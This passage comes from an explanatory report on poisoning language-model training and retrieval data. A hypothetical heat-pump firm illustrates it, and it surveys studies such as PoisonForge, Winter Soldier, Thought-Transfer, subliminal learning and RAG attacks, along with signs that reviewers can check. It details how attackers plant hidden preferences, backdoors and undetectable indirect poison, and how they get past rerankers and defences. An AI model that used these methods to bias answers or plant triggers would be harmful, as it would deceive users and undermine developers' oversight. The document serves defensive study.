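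When the task was to write a poem from a title, the models included the content in 38.8% of answers, averaged over all 16 versions of the attack. Averages for individual models ranged from 25.9% for Mistral-7B to 52.2% for Qwen-2-14B. Eleven of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the version that worked best on them, and Qwen-3-8B reached 91.5%. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to poison.

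The type of content mattered more. The following rates are averages over the 12 models when each poisoned example mentioned the content five times. With a fixed term, the models included a person's name in 50.4% of poems and a year in 64.5%. When any member of the category counted, they included a year in 77.9%, a place in 59.4%, an animal in 51.4% and a person's name in only 12.7%. The poisoned examples for years contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, so they had learned to mention years in general. With names, they mostly repeated the few they had seen. A brand name is most like a fixed term, and reducing the mentions of a fixed term from five per example to one cut the average success rate from 57.7% to 26.0%.

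The attack worked less well on the other two tasks, averaging 22.0% success when the model expanded a short summary into a story and 12.3% when it had to build a story around supplied facts. Longer answers were also harder to poison. In the single-mention version with a fixed term, success on the poem task fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000. A heat-pump recommendation is usually short, which would help the attacker, but the customer's question leaves the model much less freedom than a poem's title does.

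Most of these results come from LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. When the researchers updated all the parameters of three models, the average success rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% under LoRA. They attribute the difference to the poison's influence spreading across more parameters. The full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate ten times smaller, which may explain part of the difference. A steward needs to know how the developer will fine-tune before using either figure.

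The poisoning had little effect on unrelated tasks. The planted content appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers to 50 other tasks, although two models exceeded 1% and the worst single result was just under 6.6%. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point.

PoisonForge is good evidence that a few examples can change how a model handles a kind of task, but its design favours the attacker. The 10 poisoned examples were the only examples of the target task in the training set, so the set contained no clean poems to counteract them. A real collection of shopping advice, by contrast, would probably include honest answers about heating. The spillover tests also used other kinds of task, so they don't show whether an attacker could change a model's reply to one poem title without affecting its replies to other titles. Clean models sometimes write about birds,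 one of the planted terms, so some of the successes may have had nothing to do with the poison.

### Signs to look for, and their innocent causes

Direct poison works by resembling the target message, so it tends to be among the training examples closest to that message in meaning. A reviewer can start with a protected message, one that the defender has decided must be answered without outside influence, and read the examples closest to it.

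**Unusual density around one question.** If a fine-tuning set contains 40 questions comparing the Halvmark and Ostrel heat pumps but only two or three about any other pair, the imbalance is worth investigating even if every example looks normal. PoisonForge describes its poisoned examples as indistinguishable from clean ones, which may be true of each example alone. But sorting that dataset by task would have revealed a group of just 10 poems or stories, and in many versions of the dataset all 10 contained the same year or name. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a tenth of the feedback concerned the attacker's subject. Such a group would be harder to find in a much larger dataset with many ordinary examples of the same task.

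A high density of examples resembling the target message often has an ordinary explanation. A new product attracts questions, and some websites publish almost the same page thousands of times. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that all 4,883 pages from one site in C4, a widely used web dataset, were near-duplicates. If questions about a similar product launched at about the same time are just as common, the density probably reflects public interest.

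The reviewer should look more closely when many different questions lead to the same recommendation in the same phrases, and should count near-copies as well as exact ones, because models learn from both. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) trained a model on ten copies of a passage and then tested how well they could tell trained passages from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. The score was 0.90 for exact copies, 0.87 when each copy had four of its roughly 100 tokens changed, and 0.59 for a single copy.

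Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, though. *Merlin* (2026) cites exact-duplication rates of 6.7% for C4 and 18.6% for RealNews, a collection of news articles. In The Pile, another training dataset, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated passages also had a near-copy. Much of the repeated text that models reproduce comes from advertisements, according to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, while *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) points to famous speeches and common sayings. Repeated slogans for the Ostrel may therefore just be advertising. A repeated question with a matching recommendation is harder to explain as advertising, though it could come from a shop's standard list of customer questions.

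The poisoned answers in PoisonForge contained a year, place or name that the request did not call for. Similarly, poisoned answers in heating data might keep mentioning the Ostrel when the question is about insulation or radiators. This pattern is easier to notice across a group of answers than in a single one. A writer with a favourite example or a model generating a batch of synthetic answers can produce the same pattern, so the reviewer should check whether the odd mentions all come from one writer or one batch.

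**One-sided sources.** If all the praise for the Ostrel comes from one domain, one uploader or a few accounts created in the same week, the number of documents exaggerates how much independent support there is. Reviewers can see this from provenance, the record of where each example came from and who could have changed it. A single source can also have an innocent explanation, since manufacturers naturally praise their own products and a labelling company may give every heating question to the one contractor who knows the subject. Identical wording in supposedly independent reviews is more suspicious, as is a lack of negative reviews on sites that usually carry them.

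**Votes that favour strange answers.** In feedback data, the reviewer can look for upvoted replies that repeat a claim the user supplied, especially when similar conversations come from only a few accounts. Such replies can be innocent, because people also paste in text to be rewritten or translated and upvote good results. Honest raters also make mistakes and disagree. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) attributes noise in preference data to answers that are hard to judge, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators. Ordinary disagreement should produce mistakes in various directions, so a run of mistaken votes that all favour the Ostrel is more worrying than the same number scattered across brands.

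## Accounting for planted text that never mentions the target message

The warning signs described so far depend on planted examples that resemble the customer's question. In indirect poisoning, the planted examples contain neither the target message nor the target response, so a reviewer who reads the training examples closest to the question may find nothing wrong. Wallace and colleagues changed how a classifier judged sentences about a film by using poison that never named it. Researchers have since tried indirect poisoning on models that write text, and the results depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the model.

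### How unrelated text can change an answer

Because all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, even a training step on a soup recipe slightly changes what it would write about heat pumps. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the training texts, with $m$ and $r$ again standing for the target message and target response. If each training step has size $\eta$ and the steps are small, their combined effect is approximately

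$$\Delta \log P(r \mid m) \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log P(r \mid m) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(z_i).$$

Each gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, lists how much a small increase in each parameter would raise the log-probability of that text. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The total is positive when learning the training text also makes the target response more likely. Similar texts usually have the largest effect, as Ren and Sutherland's equation suggested, but the total can be positive even when the two texts have no words in common.

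For most training texts the product is tiny and as likely to be negative as positive. Over $n$ steps, these random pushes largely cancel, so their total grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, while the total from a push that always goes the same way grows as $n$. After 10,000 steps, a steady push one hundredth the size of a typical random one adds up to about as much as all the random ones combined.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured this in a small image network. The network trained only to match auxiliary outputs of another network, none of which stood for a digit, yet it learned to recognise handwritten digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps had an average alignment of only 0.0075 with the direction that improves digit recognition, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means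 unrelated, but the alignment was positive on 78% of steps.

Planted text can also influence a model indirectly through its meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes earlier findings that models can infer a fact during training from texts that only hint at it. A model might come to favour the Ostrel after reading many remarks about its noise and running costs, even if none of them recommends it. A reviewer could search for these remarks because they name the Ostrel, but text that works only through its effect on the parameters may contain nothing to search for.

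### Text calculated to have a chosen effect

The clearest case of indirect poisoning comes from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which aims to let the owner of a dataset tell whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and adds poison that makes a model trained on the data link the two. Putting the secret itself in the data would work better, but a developer can stop a model from repeating its training text. The researchers therefore used their own model to search for other text that would push the parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret would.

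Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, on 5 to 10 billion tokens each. Poison made up about 0.003% of the tokens in the main experiments, and 0.001% was enough in one test. The amount of poison seems to matter more than its share of the data. In the version published at the ICLR conference (2026), they diluted the same amount of poison in up to four times as much data, and the result fell only from 25% to 20% on their measure. They estimate that around 120,000 poisoned tokens are needed, although the shares they report work out to 150,000.

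Their measure counts how many tokens of the secret response appear among the model's 20 most likely choices at each position. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never trained on the poison would include any one of them with probability $q = 20/49{,}136$, or about 1 in 2,500. For a secret response $n$ tokens long, the chance of at least $k$ such hits is

$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^{j} (1-q)^{n-j}.$$

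With four secrets of five tokens each, the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave a *p*-value of about $10^{-55}$, which rules out coincidence. But this figure doesn't measure how often the model would write the secret response. A token counts as a hit even if it is only the model's twentieth choice, so a model can score a hit on "Ostrel" and still rarely write it. Larger models learned the secrets better, with hit rates for five-token responses of 20% in the smallest model, 80% in the middle one and 100% in the largest.

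The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks. In a small set of example prompts, they gave the secret response only after the secret prompt, not after ordinary sentences or other random strings. This is good evidence that indirect poison can change the answer to a single message. However, this message was easy to isolate. Bouaziz and colleagues chose random strings so that nothing else in the data would interfere, and a clean model has no settled answer to such a string. The customer's question, by contrast, resembles thousands of others, and the assistant already has a usual answer to it.

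The data contained parts of the secret, though never the whole. The poison sample that Bouaziz and colleagues print repeats several words from the response at the end of the secret, sometimes two or three in a row. The sample also reads as gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of the poison.

The data owner needs a fair amount of knowledge and computing power. The 2025 version assumed that they knew the other party's model architecture and tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The later version needs less knowledge. Poison made with one size of model worked on other sizes, and when the 360-million-parameter model used a different tokenizer, 59% of the response tokens were still hits. In both versions, the data owner must first train a model similar to the one they want to affect. The method also has a legitimate use, so a steward who finds such text may have found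 a publisher's ownership mark.

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, edited documents already in the training data instead of adding new ones. They assumed an attacker with full access to a stand-in model and a representative sample of the training data. The attacker estimates which documents most affect the chosen answer and calculates small changes to them. The study considers attackers who can edit 100 to 200 documents.

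When the researchers used the method to alter 100 of 45,000 training images and retrained the network for one pass through the data, the probability of their chosen wrong label rose in all 2,000 experiments. That label became the network's top choice in 37% of cases, up from 10%. Relabelled copies of the test image had a larger effect, which suggests that indirect poisoning is weaker than direct poisoning even where it works well.

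It had much less effect on language models. The researchers trained a model with 8 million parameters on 2.1 million simple children's stories and tried to make it write one animal's name where another belonged. They edited 100 stories, changing about a tenth of the tokens in each, and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. The intended animal's probability rose, and it rose more than the other animals' did, but the model's ranking of the animals flipped at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. The edits were also easy to see. In the printed example, they turned parts of an ordinary story into nonsense and scattered one of the two animals' names through it.

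A test on simple letter-shifting ciphers helps explain the weak result. When the model was confident of the right answer, poisoning made the wrong one somewhat more likely, but still much less likely than the right one. The attack did better when it could build on patterns the model had already learned. Even this test favoured the attacker, because the researchers changed the numerical form of the text inside the model, which nobody can do by publishing a document. If the pattern holds for larger models, an assistant that already recommends the Ostrel fairly often is more exposed than one that almost never does. Hillel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about poisoned votes.

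### Reasoning about a different subject

The heat-pump firm probably has no model resembling the developer's, but it could publish a dataset. Many developers fine-tune on public collections of reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. One such collection gets about 76,000 downloads a month. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the working in a few examples but left the questions and correct answers unchanged. They edited the working for problems on one subject, adding reasoning that would influence answers on another.

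Their attacker knows that people will fine-tune models on the dataset, but not which models or with what settings. In the main experiments the researchers poisoned 10 of 1,000 examples, all of them organic chemistry problems, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They then asked it 100 new questions on the target subject.

Asked about study materials for organic chemistry, the model recommended an invented textbook 79% of the time. Asked about online privacy, it recommended a particular VPN service, which routes a user's internet traffic through another company's servers, 69% of the time. The original model recommended neither. False claims were harder to plant. The model repeated a mistake about chemical structure in 43% of answers and an exaggeration about VPNs in 22%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that false claims conflict with what the model learned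 in pretraining, whereas a recommendation can be added to an otherwise accurate answer.

The highest rate came from a coding experiment with 200 poisoned examples among 20,000. The model imported the wrong software library in 98% of its answers to requests for web-scraping code, even though none of the poisoned tasks involved web scraping. Across four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were easier to poison.

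Comparing benchmark scores would not reveal the poisoning. When the target was the invented textbook, the poisoned model beat the original by more than 10 percentage points on each of three tests of mathematics and science. The gain came from the reasoning data as a whole, since scores stayed about level as the share of poison increased. The improvement would give a developer a reason to keep the dataset.

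Chaudhari and colleagues call their attack indirect because no training question belongs to the target subject. Under the stricter definition used for Winter Soldier, it is only partly indirect, because the reasoning steps discuss the target subject and name the product. A reviewer who checked only the questions and final answers would miss the planted text. Someone who searched the full text for "Ostrel" would find a mention of a heat pump in the middle of a chemistry problem, which is hard to explain innocently.

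The attack is selective between subjects. In the textbook experiment, the invented book never appeared in answers to 100 questions on other topics such as physics and mathematics. But every question about chemistry study materials was a target, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could change one of those answers without changing the others. The equivalent for Ostrel's maker would be an assistant that promotes Ostrel to anyone asking about heating.

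### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A model's preference can leave traces in text unrelated to that preference. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student, a fresh copy of the same original model without the owl instruction, then named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

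The same effect appeared with other animals and with trees. Misalignment, meaning a tendency to give harmful or hostile answers, also passed from teacher to student. The teacher's text could be code or mathematical reasoning as well as numbers. Language models did not reliably spot the hidden trait in the data when asked to, and the researchers saw no sign of it when they read many examples.

Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started with the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some text respond to small changes in the parameters. The two models' outputs then differ by about $J\delta$. A step of size $\eta$ that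 reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^{\top} J \delta$, and multiplying this movement by $\delta$ shows whether it goes towards the teacher:

$$\delta^{\top} (\eta J^{\top} J \delta) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^{2} \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so no text, on any subject, moves the student away from the teacher. This consistency allows small steps to add up. If the two models start with different parameters, they respond to the text differently and the expression is no longer a square, so the text can move the student either toward the teacher or away from it.

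The experiments mostly agree. Training on numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, which Cloud and colleagues think is probably because they share an origin. In a digit-recognition experiment, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports 75% accuracy for a student with the teacher's starting parameters and 9.5%, about chance, for a student without them.

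Later work found exceptions, though mostly weak ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any of the control students, and the typical rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the models started from different parameters and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of students passed that test, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Some rises were much larger, up to 61 points, so transfer between different starting models is unlikely but possible.

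Researchers also disagree about what carries the signal. Hadley and Gultepe argue that it consists of accidental connections inside the model and has no meaning. When they added random noise to the parameters and used the resulting model as both teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. They also cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or rewording the text destroys the effect. Shuffling is not a dependable remedy, however. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones that kept only the teacher's frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in their Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of open models.

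Subliminal learning has two large drawbacks for the heat-pump firm. The firm would need a copy of the model the developer will fine-tune, which it could get if the developer starts from an open model. It would also have to supply a lot of the fine-tuning data. In Cloud and colleagues' setup, the teacher generated the student's entire fine-tuning set, whereas the poisoned traces in Thought-Transfer made up only 1% of the fine-tuning data.

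The effect is also hard to aim. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied how one trait in the teacher can appear as a different trait in the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) noticed that models meant to prefer wolves often chose the wolverine. A firm trying to spread a liking for Ostrel might promote another brand instead. Students also mention their animal in answers to everyday requests, so the preference is not confined to one question. Transfer may not be limited to such general preferences, though. According to the title of a paper cited in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), subliminal learning can also transfer capabilities and backdoors.

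### Whether one fine-tuning method causes it

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, the low-compute fine-tuning method used in most of the PoisonForge experiments. LoRA's rank setting limits the number of independent directions in which each block of parameters can change. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent under full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

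They found that the effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction that an application places before a user's message. In one case, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. Under Qwen's standard prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%, below the 8.9% of the model before training.

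In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in November that the pattern across ranks came from poorly chosen training settings. Lower ranks need larger training steps. Once Feng and colleagues adjusted the step size for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

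The suspected cause is regularisation, which means anything that limits how freely training can change a model, such as a low rank. Penalising large changes had a similar effect, making high-rank students pick up a preference that they had barely acquired without the penalty. Adding more distinct examples also had this effect. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than rank-2 LoRA, and repeating a small dataset was no substitute for adding new examples. One hypothesis is that regularisation favours simple solutions and that the hidden preference is one of them.

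In a more direct counterexample, Tang and colleagues got a preference to transfer in Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) while training all its parameters with the simplest standard optimiser. This also contradicts the view in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that transfer requires an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

The replies show convincingly that LoRA makes subliminal learning much easier but is not necessary for it. In PoisonForge, direct poisoning also affected LoRA models far more easily than fully fine-tuned ones. The replies don't remove the dependence on system prompts, however, and an outsider usually doesn't know which prompt an assistant will run with. Full fine-tuning on a small dataset gives a developer some protection, but using LoRA or adding penalties to keep the model close to the original can't be relied on to keep hidden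 preferences out.

Most of this evidence concerns numbers. Phantom Transfer, a related method, uses ordinary written answers instead. With this method, preferences do pass between unrelated models, apparently because the text still contains readable hints of them.

### One message, one subject or a general preference

Only Winter Soldier shows control of a model's response to a single message, and that message was a random string. Infusion tried to change a model's choice between two words wherever that choice arose, and mostly failed. Thought-Transfer changed answers across a whole subject, while the main subliminal-learning experiments changed a general preference.

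| Study | Access assumed | Poison budget | Kind of target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouaziz and colleagues | A similar model, trained by the attacker | About 0.003% of pretraining tokens | One secret prompt made of random tokens | In the largest model, every response token was among the 20 most likely |
| Rosser and colleagues, story experiment | Full access to a stand-in model and a sample of the training data | 100 edited stories, 0.16% of those in the retrained portion | One animal's name in place of another | Probabilities shifted, but rankings flipped at about 0.1% of positions |
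| Chaudhari and colleagues, main experiments | Knowledge that people will fine-tune on the dataset | 10 of 1,000 examples | All questions on one subject | 69% to 79% for recommendations, 22% to 43% for false claims |
| Cloud and colleagues | A copy of the student's starting model | The whole fine-tuning set | A general preference or tendency | Clear transfer between copies of one model, none reliably between unrelated models |

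Thought-Transfer requires the least access of the four and gets the strongest practical result, so it is the closest to what Ostrel's maker could attempt. It also leaves the product's name in the data. The methods that hide the target better require the attacker to have a copy of the model being poisoned or a similar model.

None of these experiments changed the answer to an ordinary question while leaving its close neighbours alone.

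## Deciding which messages an attacker could foresee

An attacker has to publish poison before anyone writes the target message, so they can aim only as well as they can predict it. A steward can't check a dataset against every question people might ask, but they can work out which questions an outsider could predict and list the important ones as protected messages.

### Six levels of knowledge

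Ostrel's maker might know any of the following about the customer's message, from the most specific to the least:

- **The exact text.** A shop's website sends the assistant the same sentence whenever a customer presses a button.
- **The opening or template.** The firm knows the fixed wording of a form but not what the customer will type into it.
- **A paraphrase.** The firm knows what the customer will ask but not how they will phrase it.
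- **A name.** The message will mention the Halvmark, perhaps in a question about something other than buying.
- **The task.** Somebody will ask for a product recommendation.
- **The topic.** Somebody will ask about home heating.

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the target message turns out to be $x$, given what the attacker knows. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the amount by which the poison raises the probability of the target response to $x$. The attacker's expected success is

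$$\sum_x q(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

If the attacker knows the exact text of the customer's message, the poison has to work only on that message. If they know only the topic, the customer could send any of thousands of messages, and the attack is likely to succeed only if the poison changes the answers to most of them. The customer sends just one of those messages, so the other changes are side effects that somebody might notice.

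### Experiments that varied the attacker's knowledge

The most direct evidence comes from two related problems, extracting secrets from a model and manipulating a search system. *Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who wants a model to reveal a number from somebody else's private document. In this attack, called neural phishing, the attacker plants a few short texts in the training data before the model trains on the private document. The attacker then gives the model the words that came before the number and checks whether it continues with the right digits. The attacker therefore benefits from predicting those words, which somebody else will write.

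The researchers mostly used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and secrets of 12 digits. They trained a new model for each trial and ran at least 100 trials for each result. When the planted texts were unrelated to the private document, the model produced all the digits in about 10% of trials. The rate was about 40% when the attacker knew only that the document would open with a short biography and planted one of Alexander Hamilton. It was about two thirds when the planted opening matched the real one exactly.

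The attack never worked without poison. In the experiments with poison, its success rate ranged from 10% to 80%, depending on how much the attacker knew and how often the secret appeared in the training data. Repeating the secret once raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points.

Even vague knowledge helped a lot, and biographies that were closer to the real opening did no better than Hamilton's. The attacker with the biography also knew what kind of number to look for, unlike the attacker in the paper's baseline experiment, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that keeping a message's exact wording private gives limited protection if its general form is easy to guess.

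In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) varied the attacker's knowledge in a search system, where the attacker plants passages to appear in the results for a question. They tested nine retrievers, the models that choose which passages match a question, on a collection of 8.8 million passages and measured how often a planted passage reached the top ten.

| What the attacker knew | Planted passages | Result |
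|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | Ranked first every time, on all nine retrievers |
| The concept, with half of the questions about it as a sample | 10 | In the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions, on six of nine retrievers |
| Almost nothing beyond a broad sample of questions | 100 | In the top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen questions, on most retrievers |

The attackers who knew less also planted more passages, so the table understates how much knowledge helps. These are worst-case results, because the attacker had full access to the retriever. They also measure only whether the retriever returned a planted passage, not whether the passage changed an answer.

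*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent work on secrets, assumes that the attacker knows the layout of a form but has never seen the private number in it. With control over part of the training data and access to a similar model, this attacker extracted up to 86% of the secrets from language models. An attacker who also controlled the training procedure extracted up to 100%. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model. Training with it stopped the model from writing out the secrets, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still recover them by measuring the probability the model assigned to different candidates.

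In both extraction studies, the attacker has two advantages that the heat-pump firm lacks. The attacker writes the final prompt, so they do not have to guess a customer's wording. The secret is also already in the training data, so the poison only has to make the model more likely to memorise it, whereas the firm has to replace an answer that the assistant already gives. The studies are therefore better evidence that predicting somebody else's text helps an attacker than they are of the success rate the firm could expect.

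### What the attacker gains at each level

Knowing the exact text lets the attacker plant a copy of it, which should have the largest effect according to Ren and Sutherland's equation. It also allows subtler attacks, such as that of Bouaziz and colleagues, who could keep their secret prompt out of the data because they had chosen it themselves. Ordinary messages are this predictable mainly when software writes them, as with a web form or a file path that is the same on many computers. Targeting an exact text can have little effect on other messages, but this isn't guaranteed. In the backdoored models examined in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour.

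If a message follows a template, the attacker can copy the fixed part and guess the rest. Everyone who fills in the same form is then at risk, whatever they enter. The details may matter little. In neural phishing, the model output the secret more often when the researchers varied details of the opening, such as the person's name, job and city, than when they repeated the original exactly.

Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests that an attacker who can predict a question's meaning but not its exact wording can do almost as well as one who knows both, if they vary the wording of the poison. The poison will then also affect other people who ask the same question in their own words. Ostrel's maker would welcome the extra sales, but the more customers are affected, the more likely it is that someone will notice.

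Names are easy to predict because most questions about a product mention it by name. But a name is an imprecise target, because people mention a product for many reasons besides buying it, and the poison can also affect messages that mention related names. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), which concerns safety classifiers, poison aimed at harmless requests mentioning one AI assistant often affected requests mentioning others.

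In *PoisonForge*, an attacker who knew only the task could get planted content into many of the poems. The researchers chose creative tasks because a stray place or animal fits easily into a poem but would stand out in the answer to a mathematics problem. Product advice is a better target than mathematics in this respect, since a brand name belongs in the answer. The expected side effect is that all product advice changes, including recommendations for products that Ostrel doesn't make.

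An attack can also succeed when the attacker knows only the topic of future messages. Chaudhari and colleagues' product recommendations succeeded more often across a whole subject than PoisonForge's planted content did on average. The experiments differ too much to establish whether targeting a topic works better than targeting a task, but the result shows that a vague target doesn't always lead to a low success rate. The main drawback for the attacker is less secrecy, because anyone who asks about the subject may see the planted recommendation.

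Some backdoors respond to a topic only in combination with something else. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studies a model whose planted behaviour appeared when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the title of the fourth book would not trigger it. Testing a model with a few calm questions about heat pumps could therefore miss a behaviour that only an anxious or angry customer would trigger.

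Attackers can sometimes predict who will send a message better than what it will contain. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made speech-recognition models misbehave when they heard a particular person's voice, whatever that person said. With as little as two minutes of real recordings, the attack succeeded on 90% of the target's speech with one model and 97% with another. In the main test, the models reacted to other speakers at most 1.7% of the time. Two other models were less selective and misbehaved on 19% and 26% of other people's speech on one set of recordings. Fendley and colleagues' terminology classifies this as model poisoning, so Ostrel's maker could not do this by publishing web pages.

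### Why some targets are much harder to poison

Two equally predictable messages may not be equally easy to attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with image classifiers. They tried to make a network assign each of 100 pictures of planes to each of the nine wrong classes, repeating every attack eight times. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images.

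The average success rate was 78.94%, but few targets had a rate close to that. In 58.67% of the 900 combinations of picture and wrong class, the attack worked in all eight trials. In 17.44%, it worked less than 40% of the time. Among the combinations where it did not always succeed, the average was about 49%. A developer who relied only on the overall average would underestimate the risk for most targets and overestimate it for others.

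Success also depended on which wrong answer the attacker chose. For pictures of birds, the average success rate was 60% with the hardest wrong class and 84% with the easiest. Similarly, in the heat-pump example, it may be easier to make an assistant recommend the Ostrel than to make it claim that the Halvmark is dangerous.

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict the difficulty without attacking anything. They trained the network on clean data many times and checked its answer for each picture after every pass through the data. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, their score is

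$$\frac{1}{RE}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{E}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{ij}(x)=y\big],$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the network from training run $i$ after pass $j$, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 100 runs of 40 passes each, the score is the share of 4,000 answers that were correct. Among planes, the attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on the 50 pictures with the lowest scores and 47.28% of the time on the 50 with the highest.

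The attacker needed 50 times as much poison to achieve a similar success rate on hard pictures as on easy ones. In a test of the ten hardest and ten easiest pictures, altering 5% of the training data produced 72.5% success on the hard ones, while altering 0.1% produced 70% success on the easy ones.

The score is less useful than these extremes suggest. Across 200 randomly chosen pictures from one class, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for the main attack. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, the ranking sometimes reversed, and one attack worked on 66% of the supposedly hard targets but only 25% of the supposedly easy ones. The confidence of a single fully trained network could not replace the score. In one comparison, the network was almost completely sure of two groups of pictures, yet the attack succeeded 47% of the time on one and 91% on the other.

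These results concern classifiers and an attacker who knows the model and training data, so a developer should not apply the numbers to a chat assistant. But they are consistent with the findings of Hillel and colleagues and Rosser and colleagues that poisoning a language model worked better when it strengthened something the model already tended to do. If the assistant's choice between the two heat pumps changes from one training run to the next, that question deserves more scrutiny than one the assistant always answers the same way.

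### When the model looks up documents

Some assistants search a collection of documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A retriever selects documents that resemble the question, and sometimes a second model, called a reranker, sorts them more carefully. The language model then writes an answer from the top-ranked documents. An attacker can plant a document in the collection.

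In most experiments on this kind of attack, the attacker knows the exact question. The planted document still has two hurdles to clear. The probability that it produces the target response is

$$P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(r \mid \text{retrieved}),$$

so a persuasive document does nothing if the search never finds it. Training poison doesn't have to win a place in a search, but the model learns from it among billions of other texts, long before the question arrives.

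One planted document can be enough when few others compete with it in the search. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from each of three standard question sets, planted one document per question, and changed 61% to 91% of the answers, depending on the model and question set. However, their collections were tiny, and for one set they indexed at most 127 of the original 2.7 million genuine passages. The lowest success rates, 61% to 63%, came from the largest collection, which had about 9,000 passages, but its questions were also different.

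A reranker can make some attacks much less successful. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested 500 questions from each of three sets, with five planted documents per question. On one set, adding a reranker trained only on harmless data cut the success rate of one earlier attack from 85.8% to 3.0%, and that of another from 72.6% to 34.8%. The researchers then developed an attack aimed at systems with rerankers, which succeeded 72.2% of the time with five planted documents and 58.6% with one.

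When the system reworded the customer's question before searching, the new attack's success rate fell only from 72.2% to 63.8%. Against two dedicated defences, RobustRAG and TrustRAG, the rate was 69.2% and 48.0%. RobustRAG also raised the time for 100 questions from about 3 minutes to 25, and TrustRAG raised it to 17.

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence based on three conditions that a planted document must meet. The document must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to find it, contain text that pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and seem believable given the model's existing knowledge. The defence checks for signs of each. On three question sets, it reduced an earlier attack's success rate from 67%, 87% and 64% to 3%, 14% and 4%. Against an attacker who knew about the defence, the success rate on the first set was 32%, or 15% when the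 system always ran the final check, which added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

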